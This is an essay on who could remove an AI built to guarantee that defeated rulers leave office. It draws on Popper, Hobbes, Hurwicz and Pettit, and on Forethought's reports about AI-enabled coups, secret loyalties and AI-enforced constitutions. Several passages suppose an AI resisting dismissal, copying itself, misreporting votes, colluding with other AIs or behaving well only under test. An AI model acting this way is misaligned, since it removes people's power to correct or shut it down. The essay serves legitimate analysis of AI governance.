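# Who can remove an AI that guarantees the removability of human rulers

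## Dismissing rulers without bloodshed, and the idea of an AI that guarantees it

In 1945 the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) proposed a test for political systems, now called Popper's criterion. A system passes if its people can get rid of their government without bloodshed. Election law alone does not secure this, because a defeated government also has to leave. Whether it leaves has depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help it stay. Advanced AI could do much of their work. A ruler with an obedient machine army would not need to leave, but someone might also build an AI system to make sure that every ruler who loses the vote leaves. Such a system would need enough power to overcome any government, and it is not obvious who could then dismiss it.

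### Popper's criterion

Popper thought that political philosophers from Plato to Marx had asked the wrong question, which was who should rule: the best or the many, the workers or the capitalists. He wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) to defend democracy against the totalitarian movements of the time. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he asked in the book how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage.

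Popper believed that readers had missed his point, so he restated it in *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), an essay for the German magazine Der Spiegel. He sorted all states into those whose people can get rid of a government without bloodshed and those whose people cannot. What a state is called doesn't affect where it falls. Britain and Denmark pass the test although they are monarchies, while the German Democratic Republic failed it. Popper thought the best way to remove a government was by a vote, either in a general election or in an elected parliament.

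Popper (1988), in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, an article for The Economist, explained what is wrong with the older question. The people do not rule anywhere. Governments do, along with civil servants who are hard to hold to account. Majorities also make mistakes, and the Athenians knew that a popular vote could give a leader the powers of a tyrant. If democracy rests on the people's right to rule, it has no good answer when they vote for a dictatorship. Many constitutions require a majority of two-thirds or three-quarters for such a change, but this still allows the change, and it abandons the idea that a simple majority is the final source of power. Popper instead based democracy on avoiding tyranny, so he could hold that no majority, however large, should have the authority to abandon the rule of law by which people dismiss governments.

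Removability also changes how rulers behave while they are in office. A government that voters can throw out has a strong incentive to keep them content, Popper wrote in Der Spiegel, and it loses that incentive once it knows that ousting it would be hard. The incentive also depends on voters knowing who is responsible. Popper opposed proportional representation because he wanted election day to be a day of judgement on a government fully responsible for its record. Under coalitions, he argued, a party that loses five or ten per cent of its vote treats the loss as temporary, and its leader may stay in power with the help of a small partner. He thought a party that loses office in a two-party system has to ask what it did wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that responsibility can be unclear in a two-party system as well, since American voters often face a government divided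 between the parties and struggle to say who is responsible.

Besides his argument from incentives, Popper argued that a dictator, "even if he were benevolent", would rob everyone else of their responsibility, and so of their rights and duties. This second argument would still apply to an AI that behaved well without any fear of dismissal, though the argument from incentives would not.

Samuel Kuypers (2026) later broadened the criterion in *The Cost of Bad Rulers*. He counts delay, waste and poor information, as well as violence, among the costs of replacing a bad ruler, and says political systems should keep the total low. He applies this even to families, arguing that parents should use their authority with great restraint because their children can hardly replace them. The same reasoning would apply to any authority that people cannot realistically replace.

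Popper wrote little about the mechanisms for removing rulers, beyond urging checks and balances. In his articles of the 1980s, he explains why a people should be able to vote out its government, but he says much less about what happens if the government loses the vote and stays in power.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

A ruler who ignores a lost election needs people to guard the ministries, collect the taxes and arrest the winners. Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, starts from this fact in its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators rely on personnel for military force, civil servants for administration and a broad workforce for the economy. All of them can refuse, and Forethought calls human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power throughout history. According to the report, mature democracies rarely see coup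 attempts because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

AI that can replace those people removes the check. Forethought describes several ways in which this could happen:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** In one of its scenarios, an army facing a rival power hurriedly buys robots to replace its soldiers. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first, and so the robots carry out some illegal orders.
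- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company tells the firm's AI workforce to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of systems. Each generation passes it on, until an army buys systems that carry it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy or break into military systems that somebody else has deployed.

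A coup does not require control of a whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of it. Resistance afterwards would achieve little, because strikes and civil disobedience put little pressure on a ruler once machines do the work, and the new ruler could replace even the coup's own supporters.

Forethought supports these claims with argument and invented scenarios, since no such coup has happened. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, which was far beyond what existed when the report came out in April 2025. The dangers it describes from open or secret loyalty also depend on governments and armies deploying such systems widely. The central inference rests on weaker assumptions, because any replacement of people who might refuse orders with machines that always obey leaves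 a ruler who has lost an election with fewer people to persuade.

Forethought's remedies include rules against helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and purchases of military AI from several suppliers, so that no single person directs enough of it to seize power. Forethought also argues that autonomous military systems should sometimes refuse an order even when a commander insists that it is legal. Machines could then deny a ruler help, as soldiers can, but refusal alone would not remove the ruler. To guarantee removal, an AI would have to recognise a valid dismissal and enforce it against a ruler who resists.

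### The AI-enforced constitution

The nearest worked-out design for such an enforcer appears in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The philosopher William MacAskill condensed it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Both works assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. MacAskill imagines a dominant power, perhaps a country, an alliance or a world government, that wants to fix a constitution in place indefinitely. It would proceed as follows:

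1. Align an AGI with the constitution, so that it understands the text and has the text's enforcement as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI might run the country outright. Alternatively, the designers could build all military and police AI to obey the constitution, to prevent violations of it, and to defer to the constitutional AGI in disputes. Preventing violations includes watching for anyone who tries to build armed AI with other loyalties.
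3. Store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places, so that the loss of one copy does not matter.
4. Reload the original AGI from time to time and use it to check that newer systems, which have gone on learning, still hold to the original goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court. In a shorter summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he adds that the ghosts' views would be decisive.

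Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect this to work where written constitutions have failed, because a stored mind can judge cases that a text doesn't cover. Before storage, the AGI could go through a long series of borderline cases with the founders. When a hard question came up later, such as whether some measure counts as "preserving democracy", the institution would start fresh copies, brief each one differently, and compare their answers. If the verdict depended on the order in which the copies heard the arguments, something would have gone wrong.

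Ordinary decay is relatively easy to guard against. If an institution stores many copies of the same data, the chance that random local damage corrupts a majority of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. Computation can be protected too, since a calculation of *w* steps needs only on the order of *w* log *w* steps to hold the error rate constant as *w* grows. Destroying every copy would take a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate effort. This durability makes the enforcer less likely to fail, but could also make it harder to switch off.

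Changes in an AI's goals are harder to rule out than errors in its data. Error correction keeps stored data intact, but an AI may still come to pursue different goals as it learns about the world. Finnveden and his co-authors would therefore often reset systems to a thoroughly tested state, have systems that have changed less supervise the more experienced ones, and test them all in simulated crises. They are confident in their argument that information can be preserved and the institution defended. They are less sure that the AI can be aligned, meaning made to do what its designers intend, and kept that way. They noted that, as of 2023, nobody had solved this problem for advanced AI.

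Their account of defence against opponents assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It would use loyal AI for every essential task, so the population could not harm it by withdrawing cooperation. They estimate that even assigning one AI to watch each person would use only a small fraction of society's productive capacity, though they think much less surveillance would probably be enough. Independence from human help would make the enforcer reliable against a stubborn president, but it also raises the worry about coups, because withdrawing cooperation would no longer stop a power that had gone wrong.

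Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such stability is feasible. They do not argue that anyone should build it, and they say little about how likely it is. They call a feature of the world locked in once much of the earlier uncertainty about its long-run outcome has gone. They prefer this to the more intuitive definition, that nobody can change the feature for a very long time, because it is often hard to say who could still change it. They warn that some kinds of lock-in, such as that of bad values, could be existential catastrophes. But they think it is plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They add that an institution able to prevent revolutions could probably still let the population change the system by voting. MacAskill likewise presents the AI-enforced constitution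 as one way in which early choices could persist, not as a plan. He thinks some AI-enforced treaties would benefit both sides, though not necessarily treaties that last indefinitely.

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public over whether people should ever hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, while Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI defended human control. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will and distinguished AI that governs society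 from AI that completes a task. Axios stood by its story.

### The guarantor and its dilemma

Suppose the designers reduce the constitution to Popper's single demand, that a ruler who loses the prescribed vote leaves office without anyone having to fight to remove them. A ruler here is any person or body that holds governing power, such as a president, cabinet or ruling party. The guarantee is the standing assurance that people can dismiss rulers without bloodshed, and the guarantor is the AI system charged with upholding it. The guarantor's mandate is the written statement of what it must, may and may not do.

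The remover is the person or body entitled to dismiss the guarantor. A guarantee is defeasible if someone can cancel or override it, but calling it defeasible is not very informative without specifying who can do so. A guarantee that the sitting president can cancel protects nobody from that president, whereas one that only a large majority of citizens can cancel might. The remover's legal right is also of little use if the guarantor resists. The guarantor must therefore have corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction, replacement and shutdown by those entitled to order them, which researchers have found hard to define and harder to build.

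Anyone who can remove the guarantor may be able to end the guarantee. A president who controls that person or group could have the guarantor dismissed, lose the next election and stay in office. But if nobody can remove the guarantor, it is itself what Popper warned against, a power that people cannot get rid of without bloodshed, and perhaps not even with it. A second AI watching over the guarantor would raise the same question of who could remove the second AI.

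The exception that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make for democratic voting suggests a middle course, in which the guarantor resists every attempt to remove it except a properly conducted vote. That would at least give many people a share in the power to remove it. But a ruler who could win the vote by intimidation, or falsify the count, could use the procedure meant to keep the guarantor answerable to get rid of it. If the guarantor decided whether the vote was valid, it would be ruling on its own dismissal.

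## Deciding whether the guarantor is itself a ruler

Giving the guarantor a watcher starts an infinite regress, because each watcher needs another. If nothing stops the regress, any guarantor strong enough to do its work leads to a ruler whom nobody can dismiss, and a country that installs one to meet Popper's criterion ends up failing it. To avoid this conclusion, a designer has to reject a step in the argument and build a guarantor for which that step is false.

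### The regress argument

In its general form the argument has four premises:

1. Making an unwilling ruler leave takes more power than the ruler has.
2. Whoever holds that much power, and whom nobody can dismiss, is a ruler.
3. Whoever can dismiss the holder of that power has the greater power in turn.
4. The line of parties, each able to dismiss the one before, is finite and never returns to anyone already on it.

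It follows that there is a ruler whom nobody can dismiss. The guarantor may be able to remove a president, another party may be able to dismiss the guarantor, and so on. A country contains a limited number of people, organisations and machines, so if no party appears twice, this chain must end at a party that nobody can dismiss. That party need not be the guarantor. If a court can switch the guarantor off despite its resistance, the next question is who can dismiss the court.

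People rarely state the fourth premise, because "more powerful than" sounds like "taller than", which cannot be circular. But "able to dismiss" might be circular, with A able to dismiss B, B able to dismiss C, and C able to dismiss A. One of the replies to the argument depends on this possibility.

Thomas Hobbes (1651), in *Leviathan*, used the regress to defend absolute power. Chapter 29 includes the belief that the law binds the sovereign among the opinions that destroy states. A law above the sovereign, he argued, needs a judge to apply it and a power to punish him, and whoever holds that power is a new sovereign, who needs a third to punish him, "and so continually without end". Hobbes stopped the regress at the beginning by leaving the first sovereign above the law. He also refused to divide power, for example between an assembly that raises the money, one man who commands and a third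 party who shares in making the laws, because he thought that divided powers destroy each other. By this reasoning, a country that put a guarantor over its president would only have changed sovereigns, and would have no more protection from the new one than it had from the old.

### Whether a non-human master needs a master

Hobbes argued from what it would take to subject a sovereign to law, while Immanuel Kant argued from human character in his 1784 essay *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*. In its sixth thesis, he wrote that reasonable people want a law that limits everybody, but selfish impulses tempt each of them to exempt himself. They therefore need a master who can force them to obey. They can find this master only among human beings, who have the same impulses, so the master needs a master too. Giving the post to several people does not help, because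 each of them will abuse his freedom if nobody above him can enforce the law. Kant concluded that a complete solution is impossible, since nobody can build anything perfectly straight from the "crooked wood" of humanity.

An AI is not human, so Kant's argument leaves open whether an AI would need a master. Kant seems to have noticed that his claim had limits. He remarks in a footnote that we do not know the nature of the inhabitants of other planets, and that each of them may achieve in one lifetime what humans can hope to achieve only as a species.

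This exemption is limited, because an AI without the selfish impulses that lead human masters to go wrong could still go wrong for other reasons. A guarantor that pursued its mandate single-mindedly might resist dismissal because it expected the guarantee to fail if it were removed. Its makers' failings can also affect it, since they write its mandate and could train it to have the kind of secret loyalty that Forethought described.

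Leibniz raised a related difficulty about Hobbes's sovereign in 1677, remarking that Hobbes's proofs have a place "only in that state whose king is God" (quoted in Christopher Morris, *The Very Idea of Popular Sovereignty*, 2000). He argued that people go on following their own will unless they believe their rulers are supremely wise and capable. Even an AI that deserved such trust would have to earn it, and people would need some way to tell a trustworthy guarantor from one that behaved well only during tests.

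### Whether removing a ruler takes greater power

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper attacked the assumption behind the regress. He called it the theory of unchecked sovereignty, the belief that whoever has power can do nearly anything he likes with it and can use it to get more, so the only important question left is who should have it. Popper thought this false of every real ruler. In a passage quoted in Jan Buráň's *Was Karl Popper a Civic Republican?* (2025), he points out that even the most powerful tyrant depends on his secret police, henchmen and hangmen, and has to make concessions to them. If a ruler's power consists of other people's help, those people can end it by withholding their help, without anyone having to be stronger than the ruler.

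The philosopher Jean Hampton, in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), used the same fact against Hobbes. Hobbes's sovereign can punish one subject only if other subjects carry out the punishment. Hobbes lets every subject keep the right to defend his own life, so each continues to judge whether obedience serves him. The sovereign therefore holds power only while enough subjects judge that it does. Morris refers to her discussion when he mentions that Bishop Bramhall, a contemporary of Hobbes, thought *Leviathan* a rebel's catechism. Hobbes gives an example in the chapter that contains the regress: Julius Caesar made himself master of the senate and the people by winning the affections of his army.

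In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished a legal limit on a ruler from a superior who enforces it. Hobbes had conflated the two. Hart argued that many such limits define what counts as valid law rather than ordering the ruler to refrain from anything, so an act that oversteps them has no legal effect. A decree that a president signs after her term has ended is void, much as an unsigned cheque is, and no higher ruler has to forbid it. The rules about who may make law rest on a shared practice among judges and other officials, which can exist without anyone above it.

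Hart's argument shows that a ruler can be under a legal limit without having a superior. In practice, the limit depends on officials refusing to carry out void decrees. An official who refuses alone takes a risk, so each has reason to consider what the others will do. Dragu and Polborn (2021) argue that human rights laws can help. If everyone knows which government actions are legitimate, and knows that everyone else knows, administrators can form expectations about how their colleagues will respond to an order to violate rights.

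Popper did not think that a ruler's dependence on helpers was enough to check the ruler's power. He noted that a tyrant who bribes one section of the population can drop it for another, unless institutions enable the first section to enforce its claims. He therefore wanted institutions that balance rulers' powers against other powers.

These replies to Hobbes all require that a ruler's power come from people who can take it back. Popper himself stated this condition, saying that a ruler needs helpers unless he alone can gather enough force to overpower everybody else. A ruler with an obedient machine army might manage that, and so might a guarantor whose machines could also supply and repair themselves. Removing either would then take greater power than theirs, so the premise, though false of Caesar, would be true of the rulers people would want a guarantor against.

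Designers could try to keep the premise false. If every armed machine in the country stopped taking orders from a president at the end of her term unless she had been re-elected, Hart's void decree would be void in practice as well as in law, and nobody would have to fight her. The guarantor would only have to tell the machines who holds office. That is still a great deal of power, because in a disputed election the guarantor would decide whom the machines obey.

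The guarantor could also remain dependent on people, such as those who run its power stations and replace its chips. These workers could then stop it by refusing to work, as Hampton's subjects can stop a sovereign. But a ruler could pressure the same workers to disable the guarantor before an election, so this dependence helps only if the ruler does not control them.

### Whether those who can dismiss a ruler rule in turn

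Unlike voters, a general who can throw out a president can often give orders to the country afterward. This difference matters for the claim that whoever can dismiss a ruler holds the ruler's power.

Morris doubts that a people can be sovereign in the sense Hobbes and his successors meant, as the highest and final political authority in a territory. A people cannot express a will until somebody gives it a voting procedure, and it is hard to see how it could choose that procedure for itself. Its votes may also be cyclical, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. On some accounts, a people also intervenes only occasionally. Morris compares this with the eighteenth-century suggestion that God intervened only to set the world going, which most believers thought diminished his powers.

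He means this as criticism of popular sovereignty, but it is encouraging for the design of a guarantor. A body that can decide only whether the guarantor stays or goes, and only at set times, cannot easily use that power to govern. Dismissal by such a body would not create a new ruler each time, as dismissal by a general might. However, whoever organises the vote and carries out the result could acquire the power that the voters lack.

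Morris also denies that final power has to lie somewhere. The jurist William Blackstone claimed that every form of government contains "a supreme, irresistible, absolute, uncontrolled authority". Morris gives American political society as a counterexample. He argues that order usually results from a mixture of force, fear, habit, loyalty, coordination and much else, and that people often manage by avoiding a question they might otherwise have to fight over.

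A guarantor could disrupt this way of keeping the peace. When two bodies disagree about whether a president's term has ended, politicians can bargain and delay, but an AI instructed to remove her on a fixed date has to side with one of them. It might therefore introduce a final authority into a country that had managed without one, making the regress argument fit that country better.

Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, modelled how citizens can discipline a ruler without anyone above them, which he treats as a problem of coordinating with each other. In the basic version, the ruler faces two groups and needs the support of at least one. The ruler falls if both groups resist a violation, but if only one resists, the ruler stays in power and that group ends up worse off for having resisted.

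Suppose that the ruler wants to take 3 units of wealth from group B, and that resisting costs groups A and B 1 unit each. If both resist, B loses 1 unit instead of 3, but if B resists alone, it loses 4. B will therefore resist only if it expects A to join. A loses nothing if it doesn't resist, so it has no reason to join, and the ruler can make it even less willing by giving it a share of the 3 units.

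The outcome can change if the groups face the ruler repeatedly and agree on which acts count as violations. If A abandons B today, B may abandon A tomorrow, so A may prefer to lose 1 now to protect 3 later. A ruler who expects both groups to resist has no reason to commit a violation. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing because respecting them is in officials' own interest, and he applies the idea to the Glorious Revolution in seventeenth-century England. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast 2014) likewise traces legal order to ordinary citizens who punish violations without a central enforcer.

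The citizens in this model need no commander, so the regress does not arise. But they succeed only because joint resistance brings the ruler down. Against a guarantor that could withstand both groups, each group would lose by resisting, whether or not the other joined in. Even if the citizens agreed that the guarantor had broken its mandate, they could do nothing about it. Their agreement would matter only if the guarantor were already willing to accept dismissal, because it would then serve as a clear instruction to step down.

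### Hurwicz's ways of stopping the regress

The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the regress in his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought a husband could not trust the guards he set over his wife. Hurwicz contrasted Juvenal with Glaucon in Plato's *Republic*, who found it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

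Hurwicz disputed the claim, sometimes made by economists, that a Nash equilibrium (a situation in which no player gains by changing only their own move) enforces itself. He argued that the claim covers only moves the rules allow, while people play what he called the true game, in which they can also break the rules. Enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them. For a guarantor, the true game might include ignoring its dismissal, copying itself to other computers and misreporting the vote. These moves matter most, and a proposal that describes only what the guarantor is allowed to do omits them.

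People enforce many rules fairly well, which would be impossible if every guard needed another guard, since nobody has infinitely many. Hurwicz described several ways people manage this. Some of them would work even against a guarantor that needed no human cooperation.

| Way of stopping the regress | Hurwicz's example | Against a guarantor that needs no human help |
|---|---|---|
| Physical devices | Spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who use the wrong exit from a car park | Works if the guarantor cannot disable or bypass the device |
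| People committed to the rules | A judge who honestly applies the constitution | Fails if they can only persuade or threaten; works if the guarantor itself has this commitment |
| Ambition | Senior officials advance their careers by running a sting against colleagues who take bribes | Fails, unless the guarantor wants something that people control |
| Voters as top guardians | Voters throw out elected supervisors who tolerate corrupt enforcers | Works if the guarantor obeys the vote, or if something else can carry it out |
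| A circle of guards | Guard 1 watches the treasure, 2 watches 1, 3 watches 2, and 1 watches 3 | Works if each guard can really stop the one it watches |

Hurwicz thought physical devices were perhaps the least important of these. They matter more against an AI, because a device can work without the AI's consent. But an AI able to defeat any government might get around a switch that cuts off its electricity. The switch also creates a risk of capture, in which a ruler gains control of the guarantor or its remover. A president with access to the switch could turn the guarantor off just before an election she expected to lose.

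Hurwicz calls people committed to the rules "intervenors". They are unwilling to act illegally themselves, and they can influence others through means such as money or public respect. Money and respect would give them little influence over a guarantor that needed nothing from people. Designers could instead try to make the guarantor itself an intervenor by training it to accept a valid dismissal. Hurwicz observed that Glaucon assumed guardians were already intervenors, but designers would need evidence to assume this of a guarantor.

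Another way to stop the regress is to arrange the guards in a circle, so that the first guards the last. For example, the guarantor could remove the president, the voters could remove the guarantor, and the president would govern the voters. Elections in Hurwicz's account also form a circle, because the voters at the top are subject to the enforcers at the bottom. He assumed that voting was free. That assumption is the weakest point of a circle that includes a guarantor, because a president can use her power over the voters to make them dismiss it. Several AIs guarding one another would avoid this weakness, but they might collude.

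### Power that the guarantor never uses

Suppose nobody can dismiss the guarantor, but it behaves perfectly. In fifty years it has acted twice, each time against a president who had lost an election and refused to leave office. It may seem odd to call the guarantor a ruler.

The philosopher Philip Pettit, who has helped to revive the republican tradition in political thought, holds that freedom requires more than the absence of interference. A person who is subject to another's will is under what he calls domination, even if the other never interferes. Buráň explains this view through some of Pettit's examples. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Nora's husband worships her and lets her do whatever she wants. But under nineteenth-century law he could take all of it away if he changed his mind, and neither she nor anyone else could stop him. Similarly, a person who finds every door in a corridor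 unlocked is not free if a doorman could lock any of them as he pleased.

Popper came close to the same idea in a 1954 lecture that Buráň quotes. He imagined a world where nobody harmed anybody else because everyone was as gentle as an angel. Some people would still be stronger than others, and the weak would have no right to be left in peace. They would owe the strong gratitude for tolerating them. Popper thought that people who found this unsatisfactory would want a state that protects everyone's rights. If nobody could stop the guarantor, the public would be in the same position as the weak in Popper's example, or as Nora, even after fifty good years.

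Power over others is not always domination, however. According to Pettit, a government that interferes in people's lives does not dominate them if they share equally in controlling how it interferes. He thinks shared control requires courts, ombudsmen and other watchdogs as well as majority votes. People must also know that they have this protection, and know that others know it. A secret off switch controlled by a few engineers would not meet this condition, even if it worked.

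A defender of the guarantor could reply that domination comes in degrees, and that a narrow guarantor dominates people less than a government does. Governments tax people, imprison them and decide what their children learn. The guarantor is only allowed to make a handful of office-holders leave after a vote. This also reduces everyone's exposure to those office-holders, so there might be less domination overall.

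The guarantor might count as a ruler even if it rarely intervenes. The German jurist Carl Schmitt held that the sovereign is whoever decides in exceptional circumstances, which would make the guarantor sovereign. Morris objects that whoever decides what happens when social order breaks down need not decide other matters. His objection is weaker if the guarantor also decides when order has broken down, since it could then extend its own power.

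The defender is right that an idle guarantor does not govern as a cabinet does. But Pettit's concept of domination concerns what a power-holder is able to do, and a mandate describes only what it is allowed to do. An AI strong enough to expel any cabinet is probably strong enough to install one, in which case a narrow mandate protects people only while the AI keeps to it. A government affects far more of people's lives, but they can vote it out, and they would have no such recourse against a guarantor that no one can remove.

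Weakening the guarantor carries a danger that Hobbes saw in kings. He wrote that some kings, to gain the throne, accept less power than ruling requires. When they later have to take back the rest for public safety, their subjects see an injustice and may rebel. A guarantor too weak to restrain a determined president would face the same choice between failing and exceeding its mandate. The reply about narrowness therefore holds only if something other than the guarantor's instructions keeps it narrow, such as limits on its abilities or a remover who can stop it.

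### A test for proposals

*Sovereignty as Exchange of Political Property Rights*, an article in the journal Public Choice, defines a sovereign as a party to political exchange that does not rest on enforcement by a third party. The definition suggests a test. Imagine that the remover has dismissed the guarantor by the proper procedure and that the guarantor stays in place, and then ask:

1. Who or what stops it, and by what physical steps?
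2. Could the guarantor manage without those people, or disable that device?
3. Who decides whether the dismissal was valid, and could either the guarantor or a ruler control that decision?
4. Once the guarantor has gone, could the remover use its machines to govern?

If nothing would stop the guarantor from resisting dismissal, it is a ruler whom nobody can dismiss, however narrow its mandate. If only its own disposition to accept dismissal would stop it, people can dismiss it for as long as that disposition lasts, and the proposal is only as good as the evidence for that disposition. If some other person, body or device would stop it, the same questions apply to whoever controls that means of stopping it. These questions can safely end at a body, such as a freely voting electorate, that can have the guarantor removed but cannot govern in its place. They can also end in a circle, provided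 that each party in the circle could still act if the next one resisted.

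## Limiting what the guarantor may do

The less a guarantor can do, the less it matters whether anyone can dismiss it. Designers can therefore reduce the problem of removal by giving the guarantor only as much power as the guarantee requires. How much power that is depends on what keeps a defeated ruler in office.

The weakest power the guarantor could have is to certify, or publicly announce, that a ruler's term has ended. A stronger power would be to withhold, which means cutting the ruler off from the AI systems the government runs on, such as those that pay salaries, collect taxes and pass on orders. The strongest would be to expel the ruler by force.

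| Power | Whom it can remove | What the guarantor must know | Danger if nobody can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify | A ruler who depends on people willing to refuse orders | When the term ends, and usually who won | Small, while people can check the announcement and ignore it |
| Withhold | A ruler who depends on AI systems that the guarantor can stop | Also which services keep the ruler in power and which ones the public needs | Large, since it could halt the government over any other matter |
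| Expel | A ruler with an army of her own | Also how to overcome that army without killing anyone | Largest, since it could install rulers as well as expel them |

### A president who loses by two points

Suppose a president gets 9.8 million votes, or 49 per cent, and her challenger gets 10.2 million. She alleges that his party forged ballots, and she is still in the palace the day after her term ends.

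A guarantor that can only certify publishes the result with the tally from every polling station, so that anyone who watched a local count can compare the figures. This may be enough, because officials who would refuse the president's orders if they expected their colleagues to refuse now have a public signal to act on together. Such a signal can also come without AI. In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. But many of the nearly half of voters who chose this president may believe what she says about the ballots. The announcement will sway them only if they trust the guarantor more than they trust her, and it will have no effect on an army of obedient machines.

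A guarantor that can withhold services can stop the treasury from paying on the ruler's signature and the army's network from carrying her orders. She still has the palace and some guards, though she has to find another way to pay them. The guarantor also has to choose which services to cut. If it stopped pensions, it would hurt the public and give her someone to blame. If it left the police network running, she could use it to have the challenger arrested. She may also have prepared by keeping a few loyal battalions that take orders by radio or on paper.

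Withholding can be left to each AI system instead of one central switch. Forethought discusses training every AI system in government to follow the law rather than just its instructions or, as a minimum, requiring systems not to help undermine the constitutional order. Each would then refuse the president by itself, as officials can. Forethought leaves open which laws the systems should follow and how they should recognise a violation, and it concedes that even the minimum is hard to assess. In this case, each system would have to judge the alleged forgery for itself. Copies of one model would probably all make the same mistake at once, whereas systems from several developers might disagree, so that the tax office obeyed the president while the army obeyed her challenger.

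A guarantor that can expel her would disable the vehicles around the palace and send machines to escort her out. Since the guarantee promises removal without bloodshed, the guarantor needs either overwhelming superiority or a way into her weapons prepared in advance, and it would have that capability all the time, not only when a ruler refuses to leave. Its mistakes would be the hardest to undo. If the ballots really were forged, the guarantor has carried out a coup for the forgers, and perhaps nobody else is strong enough to return her to office.

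The guarantor should therefore need stronger evidence to use stronger powers. Suppose expelling a lawful winner would do four times as much harm as leaving a loser in office. Expulsion then does less expected harm than inaction only if the probability that the ruler lost is above 80 per cent, where the two expected harms are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). A mistaken announcement does less damage because people can examine and reject it, so a lower threshold would be enough. But writing a threshold into the mandate would constrain the guarantor only slightly if the guarantor also estimated the probability.

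### The power to decide whether the election was fair

The challenger won by 400,000 votes, so the president is right about the outcome only if the challenger's party added more than 400,000 forged ballots. If someone switched votes from the president to the challenger, slightly more than 200,000 would be enough, since each switch changes the margin by two. A guarantor could find 50,000 forged ballots and still correctly certify that the president lost.

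Other complaints have no such threshold. Employers may have threatened their workers, or a court may have disqualified a third candidate on a technicality. Nobody can count how many votes such acts changed, and election laws seldom specify how much unfairness makes a result void. The guarantor would have to decide, and would thereby determine who governs.

Benjamin Hoadly, Bishop of Bangor, identified this kind of power in *The Nature of the Kingdom, or Church, of Christ* (1717), a sermon to King George I on whether churchmen have authority over other people's consciences. He argued that whoever has "an absolute Authority to interpret" laws is "truly the Law-giver", rather than the person who first wrote them. By the same reasoning, a mandate that made the guarantor the final judge of whether elections are fair would let it write the country's election law.

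In *A Realist Conception of Law*, the American jurist John Chipman Gray contrasted judges with doctors. If all the doctors in town declare that a man has yellow fever when he only has German measles, they are wrong. But if a country's judges rule that a man whose reservoir bursts must pay for the damage, he must pay, however bad their reasons. A guarantor that reports a count is like the doctors, because other people can recount the votes and show that it was wrong. If its finding settles the matter, it is like the judges. Gray also observed that conclusive evidence is not really evidence, since it takes the place of the thing to be proved. If the guarantor's certificate were conclusive, the winner would be whomever the certificate named, regardless of how people had voted.

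A certifying guarantor can acquire this power without any change to its mandate. If the treasury and the army programmed their systems to obey whomever it certified, its announcements would have the same effect as withholding. People might also stop checking its work because they could no longer follow it. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to keep a program advisory by allowing judges to consult its predictions of reoffending but not to let it determine a sentence. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that such a line can hold while the gap in ability between judges and software is modest, because the judges can still reach their own conclusions.

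Hoadly allowed an exception for ordinary societies, where people other than the legislators may interpret the laws without bad consequences, because the legislators see what is happening and can take back the job of interpreting. Christ, he said, had not intervened since he gave his law, so men with absolute authority to interpret it would rule in his place. The founders who write a guarantor's mandate will also be gone one day, so somebody living would have to be able to overrule the guarantor's reading of it. That could not be the president whose election was in dispute, or a parliament that she controlled.

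A mandate can also leave the guarantor less to interpret. Under the Twentieth Amendment to the US Constitution, a president's term ends at noon on 20 January, whether or not a successor has qualified. A similar rule could have the speaker of parliament take over whenever a result is still in dispute on the last day of the term, and govern until a court has ordered a recount or a new election. The president would then have to leave without the guarantor ruling on the forged ballots. The guarantor would only need to check the date and whether anyone had lodged a formal complaint.

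However, a losing party could invent a complaint to keep a genuine winner out of office for some months. The president might also have made sure that the speaker was an ally. This arrangement is not neutral, but a few months under a caretaker are easier to reverse than a wrong verdict enforced by an AI that nobody can resist.

### Fichte's ephors and Constant's neutral power

The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte designed something close to a guarantor in his *Foundations of Natural Right* (1796–97). He proposed an ephorate, a body of overseers named after the magistrates who watched the kings of Sparta. The ephors would have no power to govern, but they could declare an interdict if the government broke the constitution. That would void all the government's acts from that moment. The ephors would also summon the people to judge between them and the government.

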